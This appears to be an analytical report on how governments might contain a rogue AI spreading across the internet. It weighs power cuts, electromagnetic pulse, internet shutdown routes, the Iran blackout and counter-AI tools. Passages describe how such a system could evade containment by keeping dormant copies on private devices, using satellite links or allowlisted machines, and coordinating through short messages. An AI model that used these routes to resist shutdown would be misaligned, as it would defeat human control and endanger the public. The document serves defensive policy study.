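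A power cut has a similar problem with timing. Large data centres usually have batteries that last until diesel generators start, and enough fuel to run for a day or more. Most homes and offices have no such backup. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all mains electricity for much of the day. Within hours, internet traffic had fallen by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, while many data centres kept running on generators. Cutting power to a whole region would therefore tend to stop the responders' computers before the largest AI data centres. Asking the data centres' operators to switch off would be faster and wouldn't cut off everyone else's power.

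### Electromagnetic pulse

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options for the United States if such targeted measures were not enough: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and because the US could conceivably carry them out alone at short notice.

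In his scenario, a rogue system has spread around the world or is about to, and it poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It might be able to survive without human maintainers. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres or dividing up networks. He also leaves out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which seemed hard to scale up worldwide. He does not discuss payment freezes.

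To create the pulse, the US would detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The first part of the pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. A slower part can damage long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on the first part, which has a peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre. Across a 1-centimetre antenna, that gives

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

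which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field by 20 decibels, a factor of ten, which leaves 50 volts. Large computing facilities may have walls that shield at least this well, so the pulse might destroy a household's electronics and spare the chips it was meant for.

Each warhead would also cover a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations could not all happen at once because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

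He concludes that the option makes sense only if four conditions hold:

- The pulse damages enough of the electronics the AI depends on.
- The US has enough suitable warheads and can deliver them.
- The attack harms the AI's plans more than it harms people's ability to survive and respond.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a nuclear first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold for a worldwide attack. The first is practically impossible to test without setting off a real pulse. The third could fail if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, because people would then have destroyed the communications and power they needed to fight it. If the US knew where the AI's copies were, it could cut power to those sites instead.

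### Shutting down the global internet

The internet consists of many independently run networks that pass traffic to one another, so it has no central switch. Vermeer examines three ways to interrupt it.

One way to shut down the internet is to make its networks unreachable. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If all the largest backbone networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these networks at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Other operators' monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

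A second way is to attack the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more feasible option. Many other servers keep copies of the records, which would delay the effect, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. Software that already has the numerical addresses doesn't need the names. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", and losing it might inconvenience people much more than a capable AI.

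The third way is to disable the internet's physical infrastructure. Networks connect their equipment in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them in time would be impossible, and private links and satellites would remain. However, disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

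All three methods cut off an AI system's means of action. Even if one worked completely, every copy that still had power would keep computing, and people would then have to find and remove those copies without using the internet.

### What national shutdowns achieved

A government can interrupt the internet much more thoroughly within its own borders, where it can give orders to every provider. Egypt did this during the protests of January 2011. Providers withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes within minutes, and most of the country stayed offline for about five days. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for several days, and some people dialed foreign providers over telephone lines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more.

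Afghanistan's internet shutdown in September 2025 lasted only about two days, but it shows how a shutdown can affect an emergency response. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, measured connectivity at around 1% of ordinary levels. Telephone services also failed because they used the same infrastructure. The United Nations, whose staff were helping earthquake survivors, had to fall back on radio and limited satellite links.

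Iran provides the longest test of shutting down the internet. The government restricted access on 8 January 2026 during mass protests, eased the restrictions on 23 January, and imposed them again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that the second blackout lasted 88 days. Connectivity stayed around 1% to 2% of capacity for weeks, compared with 90% to 100% before the protests, according to NetBlocks figures in Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy*.

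But much of the country's internal network still worked. The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026) describes a state-controlled domestic network on which people could reach approved sites and services. Some SIM cards had wider access. *Internet blackout leaves Iranians offline for one third of 2026* (Combs, 2026) reports that senior officials and state media kept posting on foreign social media. Cloudflare still saw a little traffic and concluded that the authorities had put some users and sites on an allowlist.

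This kind of shutdown would only partly cut off an AI system. Copies inside the country could still communicate if their machines had access to the domestic network. A copy on an allowlisted official's computer might still reach the global internet. The government could have closed these paths too, but it would have lost services it evidently wanted to keep.

People also smuggled in terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service. The authorities had tried to jam Starlink in January, and Philenews' *Ιράν*, a Greek-language report, says that connections lost about 30% of their data packets at first and up to 80% in some areas. Jamming takes continuous effort in each place, whereas an order to a provider on the ground can disconnect all its customers at once. Analysts told The National that smuggled terminals were unlikely to restore access for the whole country, but an AI system might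 need only a few of them.

Some payments also continued. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20% of its earlier level near the start of the second blackout to more than 75% by the end, while internet traffic remained below 1% of earlier levels for most of that time. This is modest evidence, because the data can't show who made the transactions or whether ordinary households could reach their money. But it suggests that cutting almost all of a country's internet traffic may not reduce its cryptocurrency payments by a similar share, because a transaction contains very little data.

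NetBlocks estimated that Iran's internet blackout had cost the economy about $1.8 billion after 1,128 hours (47 days), according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). At that rate of about $38 million a day, the loss over 88 days would be $3.4 billion. The true figure is uncertain because the estimate comes from a general model of shutdown costs and the war was damaging the economy at the same time. An economist quoted in Mint says around 10 million Iranian jobs depend directly or indirectly on the digital economy. Some people could not get their medical records after seeing a doctor.

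A global shutdown would probably cost each country more than these figures suggest. Iran had spent years preparing a domestic network, and its neighbours and trading partners stayed online. Most countries have no such network, and in a global shutdown nobody abroad could handle their payments or send them information.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option would put less strain on shared infrastructure. He describes two kinds of tool, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processor time, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

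The vermin would slow the rogue system's computation without necessarily ending it, while the hunter/killer would stop it on every machine it cleaned. The hunter/killer could also erase the system's weights there, which none of the other measures does reliably. Its main advantage is that its operators could give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue system would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

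A tool that spreads by breaking into computers is dangerous in itself and hard to control, and Vermeer suspects that one weak enough to control might be too weak to defeat the rogue system. Even an off switch built into the vermin could backfire if the rogue system found it. He considers the AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

### What officials wanted in an exercise

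RAND also asked people to imagine making these decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, where they played senior officials advising the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. The researchers, who included Vermeer, counted 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

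In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The participants mostly wanted narrower measures than a general shutdown. They asked which machines and infrastructure were most at risk, and whether the government could disconnect only those. Most of the equipment belongs to private companies, some of them foreign, and participants doubted that the government could coordinate even a targeted shutdown. Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, they suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

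Their choices depended heavily on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they favoured a forceful response and preparations for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, but identified some steps that would be useful in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. As in the Hugging Face case, a government might have to act before it knew who had launched the attack.

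The participants also asked for ways to keep the response going during a shutdown, including communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to the Chinese government. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

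An exercise like this can't show whether the measures would work. Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread very widely, and many participants said an effective response might then be nearly impossible. The results are more useful as a list of what experienced people found missing.

### Containment and neutralisation

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, proposes matching the response to the danger. He divides incidents into three classes by how much disruption of critical infrastructure the threat would justify. The measures also depend on whether a system is working against human control or the loss of control is accidental.

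| Class | Disruption justified | If the AI is an adversary | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing |
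| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of infrastructure at borders |

He suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage its measures would cause. For example, if an internet shutdown would cost a country $40 million a day and last 50 days, the government should order one only if the incident threatens at least $2 billion of damage. He expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water, so he would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power over the future.

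Each class can include measures that stop the system's computation and measures that only cut off its means of action. In Class 1, shutting down a group of servers ends the computation there, while separating two networks leaves it running on both sides. Gruetzemacher accepts that computation may continue because containment only has to stop the system from operating freely. But responders must remove the threat, a step he calls threat neutralisation, before they lift the containment.

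Neutralisation may be simple after an accident. If trading agents were driving one another to place ever larger orders, engineers could remove the connection that let them react to each other and then restart them. But an adversarial system might prepare for the shutdown by leaving dormant copies on ordinary people's devices. A dormant copy is only stored data, so there is no computation to halt and no traffic to block. It becomes dangerous again when a person or program runs it.

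To be sure that no dormant copy remained, responders would have to search every device that could store one, which is hardly possible for a whole country. Gruetzemacher mentions the drastic alternative of leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely or replacing the networks and computers. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence. People would also be tempted to reconnect early if the system showed no activity, especially if each further day cost tens of millions of dollars.

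Restoring services in the right order can reduce the risk. A government that had cut the power could disconnect the networks before restoring it, so that any copies that restarted could not communicate. Gruetzemacher also recommends that data centres have a "safe mode" for the first restart, with limited functions while engineers check for the threat. He would save hunter/killer tools for this stage because they can't immediately cut off what the system depends on.

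His framework does not cover how to detect an incident or confirm what kind it is, and he acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. These gaps matter most for the drastic measures, because a false alarm in Class 2 could itself be a catastrophe, while one in Class 0 might close one building for an afternoon.

### Whether slowing a system down is enough

Gruetzemacher answers the doubts about a global internet shutdown by arguing that even a partial one could interfere with a rogue system, although he expects the system would probably keep spreading. Vermeer likewise thinks that losing the main exchange points and cables would seriously impede a system's spread and coordination.

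How much it would slow the spread depends on the size of the model. Suppose a shutdown leaves a copy with one satellite link that carries 10 megabits a second. Sending a 13.5-gigabyte model, small enough for a home computer, takes

13.5 × 8,000 / 10 = 10,800 seconds, or 3 hours.

A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so sending it at 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days. Partial disruption of the internet is therefore a serious obstacle to sending the largest models but only modestly delays sending small ones.

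Coordination is harder to prevent because messages are short. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in July. If each were 2 kilobytes of text, sending them all over the same link would take less than two minutes. To stop coordination, responders would have to close almost every path.

Slowing the spread can still decide the outcome if responders remove copies faster than new ones appear. In a simple model, each copy produces *b* new copies a day on average, and responders remove a fraction *c* of the existing copies. The number of copies after *t* days is then

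*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × (1 + *b* − *c*)^*t*.

The table starts with 1,000 copies and uses invented rates.

| Situation | New copies per copy, *b* | Fraction removed, *c* | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 0.5 | 0.2 | About 2.6 million |
| Shutdown, responders unaffected | 0.1 | 0.2 | About 42 |
| Shutdown, responders also lose the internet | 0.1 | 0.05 | About 4,300 |

The shutdown helps a great deal in both cases, but it ends the spread only if the responders can keep working. If they lose the internet too, the number of copies keeps rising by 5% a day while the harm from the shutdown grows. Even if the responders cut the number to 42, it would return to 1,000 in about 12 days if the government then restored the internet and the original rates returned.

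The model leaves out offline copies. An internet shutdown doesn't affect them, and responders who search for suspicious traffic won't find them. They can't spread or coordinate over a network while offline, so they don't add to the growth in the table during that time. But they keep computing, they can still cause harms that need only local hardware, and any of them could restart the spread if someone reconnects it.

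The case for a partial shutdown is strongest when a large model has recently escaped, has made few copies, and depends on connections that responders can do without. It is much weaker against small models that have been spreading for months, since many copies may already be on disks and private computers. A shutdown would then harm hospitals, shops and the responders themselves just as much, but leave a large part of the system intact.

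Preparation could improve these odds. Vermeer argues that governments that agreed on plans beforehand could use rapid local and national measures and would have less need for a single global one. Gruetzemacher proposes investing in food supplies, medicine and backup power, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown that people could survive. Responders would also need a separate communications network. If they instead kept some machines connected during the shutdown, as Iranian officials did, they would first have to make sure that the rogue system was not already on them.
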